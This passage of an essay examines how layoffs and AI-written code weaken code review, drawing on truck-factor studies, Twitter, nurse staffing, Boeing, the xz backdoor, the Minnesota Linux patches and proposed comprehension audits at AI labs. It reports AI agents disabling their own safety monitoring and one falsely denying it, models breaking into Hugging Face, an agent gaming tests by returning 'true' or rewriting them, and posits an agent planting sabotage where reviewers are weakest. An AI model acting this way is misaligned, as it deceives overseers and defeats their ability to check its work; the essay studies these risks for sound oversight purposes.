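Engineers measure the risk of losing key people with the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before a project was in serious trouble. Suppose an online shop's code has ten files. Ana is the only person who understands the four payment files, Ben the three catalogue files, Carla the two delivery files and Dev the search file. If serious trouble means that more than half of the files have nobody left who understands them, the shop's truck factor is two, because losing Ana and Ben leaves only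 three files covered. The truck factor for the payment code alone is one, because only Ana understands it.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues automated this calculation in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). Their program uses a project's history to estimate each file's main authors, giving most weight to whoever created the file. It then repeatedly removes the person with the most files until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Of 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

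These estimates are rough. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed the projects' developers, only 53% of the valid answers agreed even partly with the estimates. For Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, the program's estimate was 250 when it counted the thousands of short installation recipes that outsiders contribute, and two when it didn't.

Counting only authors also overlooks what people learn by reviewing code. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) studied five large projects and counted a file as at risk if at most one active developer knew it. On average, 80% of files were at risk when only authors were assumed to know a file, and 33% when reviewers were included.

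The 33% figure is probably too low because it assumes that a reviewer knows every file in a change she approved, even if she left no comment. The figure should become less reliable as such approvals become more common. If reviewers stop reading carefully, engineers who leave take knowledge that nobody else picked up, so a layoff can do more harm after the amount of code has grown.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI-written code also undermines the estimates, because they all assume that whoever wrote the code understood it, at least for a while. An engineer who merges an agent's work may understand all of it or none of it, and the project's history looks the same either way. Wheeler concludes that these measures are now meaningless and that no adjustment can fix them.

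That claim goes too far without data. A measure can be useful even when it is often wrong about individuals, and people who merge many changes to the payment code may still tend to know more about it than people who merge none. But the link between authorship and knowledge has surely weakened, so a manager who relies on authorship records may be wrongly reassured about whom the company can spare. Companies could test Wheeler's prediction that some teams with healthy truck factors will struggle to resolve incidents because nobody understands the code.

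### How much knowledge leaves

Rigby, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured how many files were abandoned when developers left a project at Avaya and Chrome. They counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files a quarter, and they estimated that it would lose about 800, or 3.8 times the average, in the worst 5% of quarters. They extrapolated that estimate from only eight quarters of data, but Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found the same pattern in eight open-source projects, where losses in the worst quarters were 1.9 to 11.4 times the average.

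Abandoned code tends to stay in use. In five of those eight projects, more than half of the abandoned files were still there two years later, and nobody had edited them enough to count as taking them over. Some of that code may work and need no attention. When abandoned code does need a change, the reviewer may have nobody to ask why it was written that way.

Both studies also simulated the same number of people leaving at random. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones, probably because the most involved developers are the least likely to leave voluntarily. A layoff can remove this protection. Managers can keep the engineers who hold rare knowledge if they know who they are, but cutting the highest-paid staff may cause greater losses than choosing people at random.

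When engineers leave, those who remain have to take over their files. Wilson (2021), in a review of the study by Rigby and colleagues, notes that 81% of the developers who took over abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year of experience, and often many more, compared with 54% in Chrome. Experienced developers are best placed to review other engineers' code, so the company can lose some of their reviewing time as well as that of the engineer who left.

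### Mozilla's sudden exit from Rust

Most of these studies compare parts of a project that differ in many ways besides turnover. A sudden layoff gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In August 2020, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, laid off many of the people working on Rust, a programming language it had developed and released for anyone to use. Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, estimate that weekly commits to public Rust projects immediately fell 9% below the earlier trend.

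Identifiable Mozilla staff had made only 1.1% of those commits in the first half of the year, so most of the fall came from other people. Former Mozilla developers and their close collaborators resumed or continued work fairly quickly, while developers with weaker ties to them were still doing less six months later. Németh and Wachs think Mozilla's backing had been a sign that Rust was a safe choice.

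The layoff therefore changed the behaviour of people who hadn't lost their jobs. Gergely says the threat of a layoff did the same at Meta. But the study measured activity, not defects. It also describes an unusually mild case, because anyone can keep working on an open-source project after being laid off, whereas an engineer laid off from a bank loses access to the bank's code the same day.

### Twitter after 2022

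Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and immediately began to cut its staff. By the end of February 2023, it had fewer than 2,000 employees, down from 7,500, according to the NZ Herald. People who think technology companies employ too many engineers point out that the service kept running, while critics point to its failures.

Twitter had at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks published in Jordan News' *‘Sometimes things break’*. If outages had kept occurring at random at the 2022 rate, the chance of four or more in a given month would be less than 1%. But journalists wrote about February because it was bad, and one underlying problem can cause several outages. The figures suggest that reliability got worse, but they don't show by how much or for how long. Semafor reported more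 intermittent failures in April.

One of the February outages closely matches the risk that the truck factor measures. Prakash (2023), in *Twitter’s Wednesday outage was reportedly because an employee accidentally deleted data*, relays a report that the team able to fix the problem had left in November. Someone can delete data at a fully staffed company too, but the departures would have affected how long the repair took.

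Less visible safeguards seem to have suffered more. In a September 2023 court filing, the US Justice Department described testimony from former Twitter executives that about half of the controls in the company's information security program had no designated owner because so many people had left, and that nobody was responsible for about 37% of its privacy controls (Fortune, 2023). The department also said that Twitter launched its paid subscription without the usual security and privacy review because Musk had ordered it so quickly.

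The department was opposing X in court, so it had reason to select the most damaging testimony. X complained, according to Newsday, that regulators had asked too many questions after the takeover. Still, a control that nobody is responsible for is a fairly concrete fact, and outages would not reveal it, because a service can stay online for months while nobody checks who can read its users' data.

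Twitter lost almost three-quarters of its staff without its main product collapsing, which is strong evidence against the most dramatic predictions about staff cuts. But it is weak evidence about how cuts affect code review, because the new owner was also changing the product in a hurry, and nobody has published how many defects Twitter's reviewers caught before and after. The remaining engineers also inherited monitoring and recovery systems that a much larger staff had built, and they weren't using coding agents to produce several times as much code.

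### Nurses and patient deaths

Hospitals provide much better data on what happens when fewer people watch for problems. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) compared 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania, using records of 232,342 surgical patients and a survey of 10,184 nurses. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days. At that rate, the odds would be about 31% higher with eight patients per nurse than with four (1.07⁴).

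The number of patients per nurse is similar to the number of code changes per reviewer, and it can rise because there are more patients or fewer nurses. But hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or management. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and for some features of the hospitals, but this can't rule out that equipment or management affected the results.

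Laws that set a minimum number of nurses allow a better test, because they change staffing for a reason other than a hospital's own finances. The results conflict. *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found that California's law increased staffing at hospitals that had been below the minimum but did not improve their measured patient safety relative to other hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar policy in Queensland, Australia, where the odds of death fell by 11% in 27 hospitals that had to comply but did not fall in 28 that did not have to.

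Strikes are more like a sudden layoff. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, compared patients admitted to New York hospitals during nurses' strikes with patients at the same hospitals at other times. Deaths in hospital were about 18% higher during strikes. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't, which suggests that qualified outsiders can't quickly replace staff who know the workplace. Woodruff makes a similar argument about code reviewers.

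The size of these effects doesn't carry over to software. A nurse may have only minutes to notice that a patient is getting worse, and can't undo the harm the way an engineer can restore an earlier version of code. Still, the strike results make it harder to argue that staffing is linked to safety only because good hospitals have more nurses.

### Boeing's inspectors

Boeing's plan to cut quality inspectors was closer to replacing reviewers with automated checks. Gates reported in The Seattle Times' *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019) that the company intended to cut up to 900 of its roughly 3,000 inspectors over two years. Boeing argued that more precise machines and tools made a second person's check unnecessary for many tasks.

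In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2025), in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, found that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel in the factory for a repair but had not recorded doing so, so nobody did the inspection that the record would have triggered. The board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. Many people connected the accident to staff cuts, but the board's findings support a narrower conclusion.

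The board did not name the 2019 plan as a cause, and Boeing said after the accident that it had 20% more inspectors than in 2019. An extra inspector would have helped only if someone had told her that the panel had been opened. Amazon's outage of 5 March 2026 also involved a change made without the required approval.

The investigation did find that the factory's door team lacked a particular kind of experience. Only one of its 24 members had ever opened such a panel, and he was on holiday. The team's truck factor for that job was therefore one, even though it seemed to have enough people.

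### Struggling firms

A simple comparison of companies that laid people off with companies that didn't would make layoffs look harmful even if they had no effect. Companies in financial trouble lay people off, but they also have other reasons to have more failures, such as old equipment, cheaper suppliers and rushed schedules. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall products. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found more workplace injuries at firms short of money.

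Adjusting for a company's finances helps, but if a layoff causes failures that then reduce profits, comparing only companies with equally low profits hides some of the harm. It is safer to use financial figures from before the layoff or to compare teams within one company, although managers don't choose at random which teams to cut.

In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2020) hired people for two call-centre shifts and randomly assigned them to groups with or without a layoff. In the layoff group, 20% of workers lost their jobs between the shifts. Those who stayed were 12% less productive than workers in the groups without a layoff. They had not taken over their colleagues' work or lost access to their colleagues' knowledge, and the researchers traced the drop to workers' sense that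 the employer had been unfair.

If the remaining reviewers reacted the same way and each did 12% less work, a 20% layoff would cut review capacity by about 30% (1 − 0.8 × 0.88). Engineers with careers to protect may respond differently from people hired for two shifts, and some would work harder for fear of being laid off next.

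## Deliberate sabotage, and review inside AI laboratories

A saboteur can choose where to put a defect, whereas an accidental one can fall anywhere in a company's code, including the parts that reviewers know best. The chance of catching sabotage therefore depends on how good review is at its weakest point, and the catch rates from experiments on reviewers don't apply. Researchers planted the faults in those experiments, but they chose typical mistakes and didn't adapt them to what a particular team was likely to miss.

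### Average and weakest catch rates

Suppose the online shop's code has four parts that change equally often. Reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the payment code, 50% in the catalogue, 40% in delivery and 30% in search, so they catch 45% of accidental defects overall. A saboteur who knows these rates and can do harm from any part of the code would choose search, where reviewers catch only 30%. The table compares these results with two ways of cutting reviewers' reading by a quarter, and with the departure of the one reviewer who understands the search code, which lowers the catch rate there to 10%.

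| | Accidental defects caught | Sabotage caught |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 45% | 30% |
| Stop reviewing the search code | 38% | 0% |
| Skip a random quarter of the changes in every part | 34% | 23% |
| Lose the search expert | 40% | 10% |

If the shop is concerned only with accidents, it should skip the search code, where reading finds the fewest defects, but a saboteur could then hide defects there. Skipping changes at random lets slightly more accidents through but leaves no part of the code that nobody reads, which supports Bartolucci and Vivo's advice to inspect some changes at random. Losing the search expert lowers the catch rate for accidents by only five percentage points, so a manager who watched that figure would think the departure had done little harm.

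The example probably exaggerates the danger, because few saboteurs would know so exactly what reviewers miss. An engineer on the team might have a fair idea, though, and so might an AI agent with access to years of review comments.

Reviewers also have an advantage against sabotage, because a fault that the team recognizes as deliberate is a reason to reread everything the author has submitted, whereas an honest mistake is only a weak reason to doubt the author's other work. But deliberate faults are hard to recognize. If reviewers catch 60% of attempts and take each one for a mistake, a saboteur who tries four times will succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

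### The xz Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In March 2024, an engineer discovered that its two latest versions contained a backdoor, a hidden way for whoever planted it to run commands on other people's computers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after winning the maintainer's trust with useful work.

*A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) reprints emails from before the attack. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, told users that xz was an unpaid hobby project, that his resources were too limited, and that long-term mental health problems had reduced his ability to care for it. Two users complained about slow progress and urged him to hand over some or all of the work, but neither offered to do any. Jia Tan was already helping, and Collin soon described him as practically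 a co-maintainer. Mensching wonders whether one of the complainers was an accomplice.

The shortage of people therefore made a reviewer more likely to miss something, and also helped the saboteur become one of the people who decided what went into the program. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) likewise emphasizes that the attackers exploited the way the project was run, as well as its code. An outsider would find it harder to gain this power at a company, which knows who its employees are. But a depleted team may also give approval rights to a contractor or an AI agent because their work has been helpful so far.

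Collin had long wanted a co-maintainer. He explained that one would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in this particular program.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Postgres database, found the backdoor while measuring small differences in speed, not through code review. In *A backdoor in xz*, posted as andresfreund (2024), he wrote that login processes on his machine were using a surprising amount of processor time, and that he then remembered an odd warning from an automated test of Postgres a few weeks earlier. The discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote. Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, says it came weeks before the backdoor would have entered Debian and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux.

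Freund was also unusually well prepared. On the podcast Oxide and Friends, he said that he had worked on Postgres for about 15 years and was probably among its developers who did the most work on performance. He had no particular knowledge of xz's code when he began, but he knew how much work a computer should be doing and had time to pursue an oddity in a program that wasn't his. A company could lay off someone like him without any change in its review statistics.

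Freund could examine xz because its code is public. Far fewer people could stumble on a backdoor in a company's private code. Still, one lucky discovery can't show how often sabotage goes undetected, because nobody can count the hidden cases.

Repairing the damage took much longer than finding it. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), dates the first clean releases and the first full version of his review notes to 29 May, two months after Freund's warning.

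### The test patches sent to Linux

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried to measure detection directly. In August 2020, they used false names to send four changes, all meant to be faulty, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without asking for consent. Maintainers rejected three and accepted one, which turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) that the review process had worked as intended.

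Three catches out of three is weak evidence, though. Maintainers who caught only half of such faults would still catch all three one time in eight. The kernel maintainers also didn't always reject the changes because of the planted fault, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Kroah-Hartman (2025), who maintains the kernel's stable releases and led the response, presents the result in *Trust and the Linux kernel* as proof that the kernel's way of working succeeds, then adds, "We got lucky".

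The kernel developers' response produced better evidence than the experiment did. LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that the university sent some poor-quality patches in April 2021 and that Kroah-Hartman took them for another attack. He asked other maintainers to stop accepting the university's work, and kernel developers reread 435 changes that they had already merged. They found 39 that needed fixing and another 25 that someone had since fixed or removed. Together these are about 15% of the total, although Kroah-Hartman gives about 20%.

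So maintainers had accepted dozens of honest mistakes from the university but none of the three planted faults. This doesn't show that sabotage is easier to catch, because the university had sent hundreds of honest changes and the board did not count the faulty ones that maintainers had refused. Almost all the merged changes dealt with error handling in obscure drivers (programs that operate particular devices), which few people are likely to know well. The honest mistakes are probably a better guide to what a determined saboteur could get merged, because there are many more of them and each one passed a real review.

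Kernel developers disagreed about how much intent matters. An article on the affair argued that without more careful review, many bugs would keep getting in, and whether they were deliberate would hardly matter. A reader, PengZheng (2021), replied in *An update on the UMN affair* that malicious changes could be much harder to find. Both points seem right. Better review would reduce both kinds of fault, but reviewers would probably catch no larger a share of sabotage than of honest mistakes. In an email thread that Brauner joined, one developer thought it obvious that someone who tried hard enough could get malicious code into any open-source project.

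The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed that the April patches were submitted in good faith. But after one deception, maintainers could no longer tell poor work from malice, and checking took a lot of work. The rereading took about two weeks and 95 developers by Kroah-Hartman's count, or 85 according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board described the time of reviewers and maintainers as the community's scarcest resource. One of them had spent time teaching a supposed beginner to correct a fault that the person had planted. The board recommended that the university review its own patches before sending them, which would shift more of the work to the patch authors.

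A company that caught an AI agent committing sabotage would have far more to reread. At the imaginary company, agents write about 2,000 changes a month. Rereading a year of them at 46 minutes each would take 18,400 hours. Its 80 reviewers would need eleven and a half months to do this, even if they spent all their reading time on it. The 100 reviewers it had before the layoff would have needed about nine months. Either way, the company would probably have to rely on AI for most of the rereading, or throw much of the code away.

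### Review at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies use AI-written code to train, test and monitor their next models. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in this code can pass into a trained model, where they may be undetectable. Even if the company finds one, it must retrain the model to remove it.

These companies are short of review time mostly because they produce more code, not because they have laid off reviewers, so their experience is evidence about the effects of code volume. At Anthropic, where merged code per engineer rose eightfold in about two years, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

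In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. It defined this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote in July that the company was at the third step of a scale of AI adoption and pushing toward the fourth. At the third step, a company relies on automatic reviews and on controlling what its agents receive, and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents.

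OpenAI's president says that a human is responsible for all merged code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. A colleague who posts as roon says staff have no real choice but to ask one AI model to read another's output, and thinks people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

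Bodkin and colleagues quote these remarks as signs that human oversight is weakening. The remarks are the impressions of a few people, and staff who worry about the change have more reason to write about it.

Both companies publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work. These figures don't measure how well people understand the code, because someone may intervene after reading it or merely because the program failed. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has said at what level of any such measure it would limit its use of AI.

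In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Like the Linux maintainers in April 2021, OpenAI knew what had happened but not the motive.

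The false denial is a particular problem for code review, because reviewers usually ask the author about a change that looks odd. If they can't rely on an agent's answer, they need a trustworthy record of what it did or a person who understands the work.

Monitoring also does little good if nobody acts on the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A security monitoring tool raised one alert on 27 June. Staff may have been too busy to investigate it, or may have seen too many false alarms to take it seriously. Freund, by contrast, investigated with only a slow login process and an old test complaint to go on.

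### How comprehension audits would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which directly test whether people at leading AI companies understand the work they are responsible for. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. A contribution can include hundreds of commits and many pull requests, so the audit tests whether people understand how the pieces work together, which reviewers of single changes may never consider.

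The auditors would preferably come from outside the company, but they would need expert technical knowledge and months of access to its code and records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

Auditors first study the contribution without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, at least one team member has to give a good explanation. The standard is lower for experimental results, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers across the field understand that poorly.

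The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A team has built a system, mostly with AI-written code, that runs many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the lead says the system leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the run's missing results with the median score of the finished runs, so the system could promote an unfinished run. Nobody in the meeting knows whether it ever has. The team fails the audit, although the tests had passed and someone had reviewed every pull request.

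After a failed audit, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. For smaller gaps, auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know.

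### Cost, sampling and rehearsed answers

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of work by auditors and 150 by the company's staff, or about 52 hours per audit. This excludes the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access. If the imaginary company ran 17 audits a quarter with its own reviewers, the audits would take almost a fifth of the reviewers' reading time. Bodkin and colleagues consider the audits well worth the effort at leading AI companies, where they think the danger is greatest, but accept that the shortage of experts may make audits hard to use more widely.

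Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 17 audits finds a failure is 99% if a quarter of contributions would fail, but 58% if one in 20 would. Bodkin and colleagues reply that they designed the audits mainly to detect a systematic loss of understanding. For rarer failures, they propose that auditors look for warning signs, such as a team merging much more code while its reviewers comment less.

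That reply is reasonable for a general decline, but it doesn't help much with a single act of sabotage. If one contribution in 1,000 contained a planted fault, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of including it. An audit would also be a poor test of a human saboteur, who may understand the code better than anyone. Jia Tan could presumably have answered questions about xz well. The method is more promising when an agent has planted the fault, because the people responsible have to explain code they didn't write and might find the fault while trying to understand it.

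A team might also study its code just before the meeting or recite answers that an AI wrote. The short notice limits how much people can learn, and unplanned follow-up questions make recited answers easier to spot. Auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, and participants have to disclose anything they learned afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues hope that protecting individuals from punishment will reduce the temptation to cheat. It probably will, but a failed audit can still stop a release, so a team with a deadline has a strong reason to hide what it doesn't understand.

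The audits have so far only been proposed. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial in which auditors would grade each contribution separately before comparing their results, aiming to agree at least 90% of the time. The trial would show whether the grades are consistent and what the audits cost, but it might not show whether the audits work. If auditors found few gaps, it could be because the staff understood their code or because the auditors were bad at noticing when they didn't.

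The proposal also includes a rule for staff departures that would be useful at any company that lays off engineers. When the person responsible for a piece of work leaves, those who continue to build on it must show within a set time that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. After a large layoff, many of these demonstrations would be due at once, while the engineers preparing for them were also taking over their former colleagues' reviews.

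## Whether automated checks can replace the missing reviewers

An engineer who takes over a laid-off colleague's reviews needs time to learn the code. An AI reviewer can start at once and read every change within minutes at any hour, and it has no deadlines of its own. If it also finds faults that hurried people miss, a company might lose little by cutting reviewers.

### The case against human review

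In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains how StrongDM, where he is chief technology officer, came to forbid people to write or review the code its AI agents work on. He and two colleagues started an AI team in July 2025 and decided on the first day to write nothing by hand. They made little progress until they added tests, and then the agent began to get around them. It could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match the code.

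The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe a user completing a whole task, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates what share of the trial runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

StrongDM therefore checks the program's behavior extensively, but nobody reads the code. A good argument for this is that a careful person finds only about a third of the defects in a large change and has to start again with the next one, while a scenario can run after every change at little cost. But McCarthy gives no figures for defects that reach StrongDM's customers, so it's hard to judge how well the method works.

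*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which an AI model has to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An early agent solved about 12.5% of the tasks, and the best solved more than 70% by late 2025. But in each task somebody had already noticed and described the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

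Cloudflare runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Matthew Prince told investors on 7 May that AI agents now review all production code contributed by the company's research and development staff. He predicted a large rise in reliability across the industry, because a "tireless and uncorrelated set of eyes" could compare each change with ten years of past incidents.

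On the same call, Prince announced that Cloudflare was cutting more than 1,100 jobs, about a fifth of its staff. But he also wrote that the cuts affected "very few engineers", according to the technology news site The Stack, so Cloudflare is mainly an example of a company adding automated review while keeping the people who can review code.

Cloudflare's engineers had also been more cautious than Prince. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), which the company published 17 days before the call, says the system isn't a replacement for human review, "at least not yet with today's models". It lists faults that AI reviewers regularly struggle with, including changes that break another system and bugs that depend on exact timing. The clash between gift cards and refunds is an example of the first, and the card that a customer can spend twice is an example of the second.

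### What the companies that build the tools report

Anthropic began selling an automated reviewer in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, and rank what remains by severity. People still decide whether to approve a change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. The 54% presumably includes pull requests where the tool made the comments. The tool raised at least one issue in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

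Two of Anthropic's examples show why such a tool is worth having. In one, an engineer made a routine-looking change to a single line that would have stopped a service from authenticating anyone. The tool flagged the change, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem. In the other, the tool was reviewing code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found that an older bug in adjacent code was silently erasing stored encryption keys. A person reviewing the new lines would have had little reason to look there.

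Anthropic also says its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may ignore it instead of marking it incorrect. The figures also leave out the bugs the tool missed, and Anthropic has an interest in good results.

Cloudflare built a system in which up to seven specialized agents examine a change and a coordinating agent combines their findings. In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests and produced 159,103 findings. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6% of the pull requests, the result Cloudflare is proudest of. But the system is deliberately lenient and approves a change even if it has one warning, so most engineers would never have needed to override it. The override rate also doesn't measure missed defects, because engineers don't override approvals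 they are happy with.

Automated review can cost more or less than the reading time it replaces, depending on the tool. Anthropic's tool costs about $15 to $25 per review, so the imaginary company would pay about $60,000 a month to review its 3,000 changes. Cloudflare's system averages $1.19 per review and 2.7 reviews per pull request, which would come to just under $10,000. The 400 hours of reading that the company lost in its layoff had cost $40,000, at $100 an hour. Those hours would have covered only about 525 changes, while automated review covers every change.

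### What independent tests found

To measure what an AI reviewer misses, researchers need changes with known faults. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that open-source Python projects had eventually fixed, traced each to the pull request that seemed to have introduced it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers. On a set of 174, the best systems found about 33% of the known defects, including 46% to 49% of severe ones and about 26% of medium ones.

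Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. Developers could reasonably like such a tool even though it misses too many defects to be relied on. Companies choosing an automated reviewer should test it on their own past bugs.

Every defect in this test had already passed whatever checks its project used, so the 33% is a rough estimate of the share of remaining defects that AI would catch after human review. At the imaginary company, 108 defects a month escape after the layoff and the switch to agents. An AI reviewer that caught a third of them would stop about 36, more than three times the 10 or 11 that the lost reviewers would have caught. But 72 would still escape, compared with 23 before the company adopted agents. On these numbers, automated review would more than offset the layoff but fall well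 short of offsetting the growth in code.

This estimate favors the AI because Pereira and colleagues removed bugs that an AI model judged impossible to recognize from the code change alone. Those are the bugs for which a company most needs somebody who knows the rest of the system. The models' training data may also include some of the later fixes, because the projects are public and popular. The calculation assumes that people keep reading as carefully as before, which they may not do once an AI has approved the change.

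Other researchers have measured AI reviewers against human reviewers' comments. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight AI models 350 pull requests and found that they raised 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) used a stricter method. It turned human comments into tests, gave an AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests when the comments came from Claude Code and 23.1% when they came from PR-Agent, an open-source reviewer. Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments per change, while people had written 1.3.

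An AI can't beat people in a test of this kind, because it gets no credit for finding faults they overlooked. Some human comments also concern design or taste, on which reviewers disagree. Still, these AI reviewers found about a third of the defects that people had missed and at most about a third of the issues that people had caught. These results support adding AI to a company's existing reviewers, but not replacing them with it.

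Kumar also found that all eight models did worse when they received more information about the surrounding code. If this holds generally, giving an AI reviewer the refund system's code may not help it notice the clash with gift cards. But the prompts in this test were short, and Kumar chose what went into them. Current agents can search a codebase themselves and read only what they need, so the result may have more to do with those prompts than with AI review.

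Some published scores are higher. CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review* reprints results for 11 tools from a benchmark by another company, Martian. Recall, the share of the relevant issues a tool found, ranged from 37% to 69%, and precision, the share of its comments that counted as correct, ranged from 27% to 62%. CodeAnt AI sells the tool that came third. The benchmark relies on which comments developers acted on, and Qodo, a competing vendor, points out in *AI code review benchmarks* that this is only a rough sign of whether a comment was right. Qodo adds that several of the public leaderboards grew out of the same 50 pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

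All these scores probably understate how well the best AI reviewers now perform. The strongest model that Pereira and colleagues tested on its own was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. How much better the new models are at review matters because an AI reviewer would have to catch 79% of the defects that people miss to bring the imaginary company back to 23 escapes a month.

### False alarms

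*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular automated reviewer, that developers on GitHub had replied to by September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Among the comments about faults in what the code did, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid, for example because the fault didn't exist or somebody had already dealt with it.

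The true rejection rate may well be lower. Fewer than one in ten of CodeRabbit's comments got any reply, and developers who disagreed may have been more likely to reply, since those who agreed could just fix the code. The accepted share had also been rising since the tool's release. Even so, someone has to check each comment, and a team that keeps finding nothing wrong with the flagged code will start to ignore the tool.

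A company can reduce false alarms by filtering the review tool's comments. Lin and colleagues had moderate success training small AI models to predict which comments developers would reject. Cloudflare tells its agents in detail what not to report, and its coordinating agent discards findings that look speculative. Such filters surely make the tool more pleasant to use, but they may also discard some of the most valuable findings, because a subtle defect often looks speculative until somebody works out the sequence of events that triggers it.

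### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, 9% of defects get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30% get past both. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

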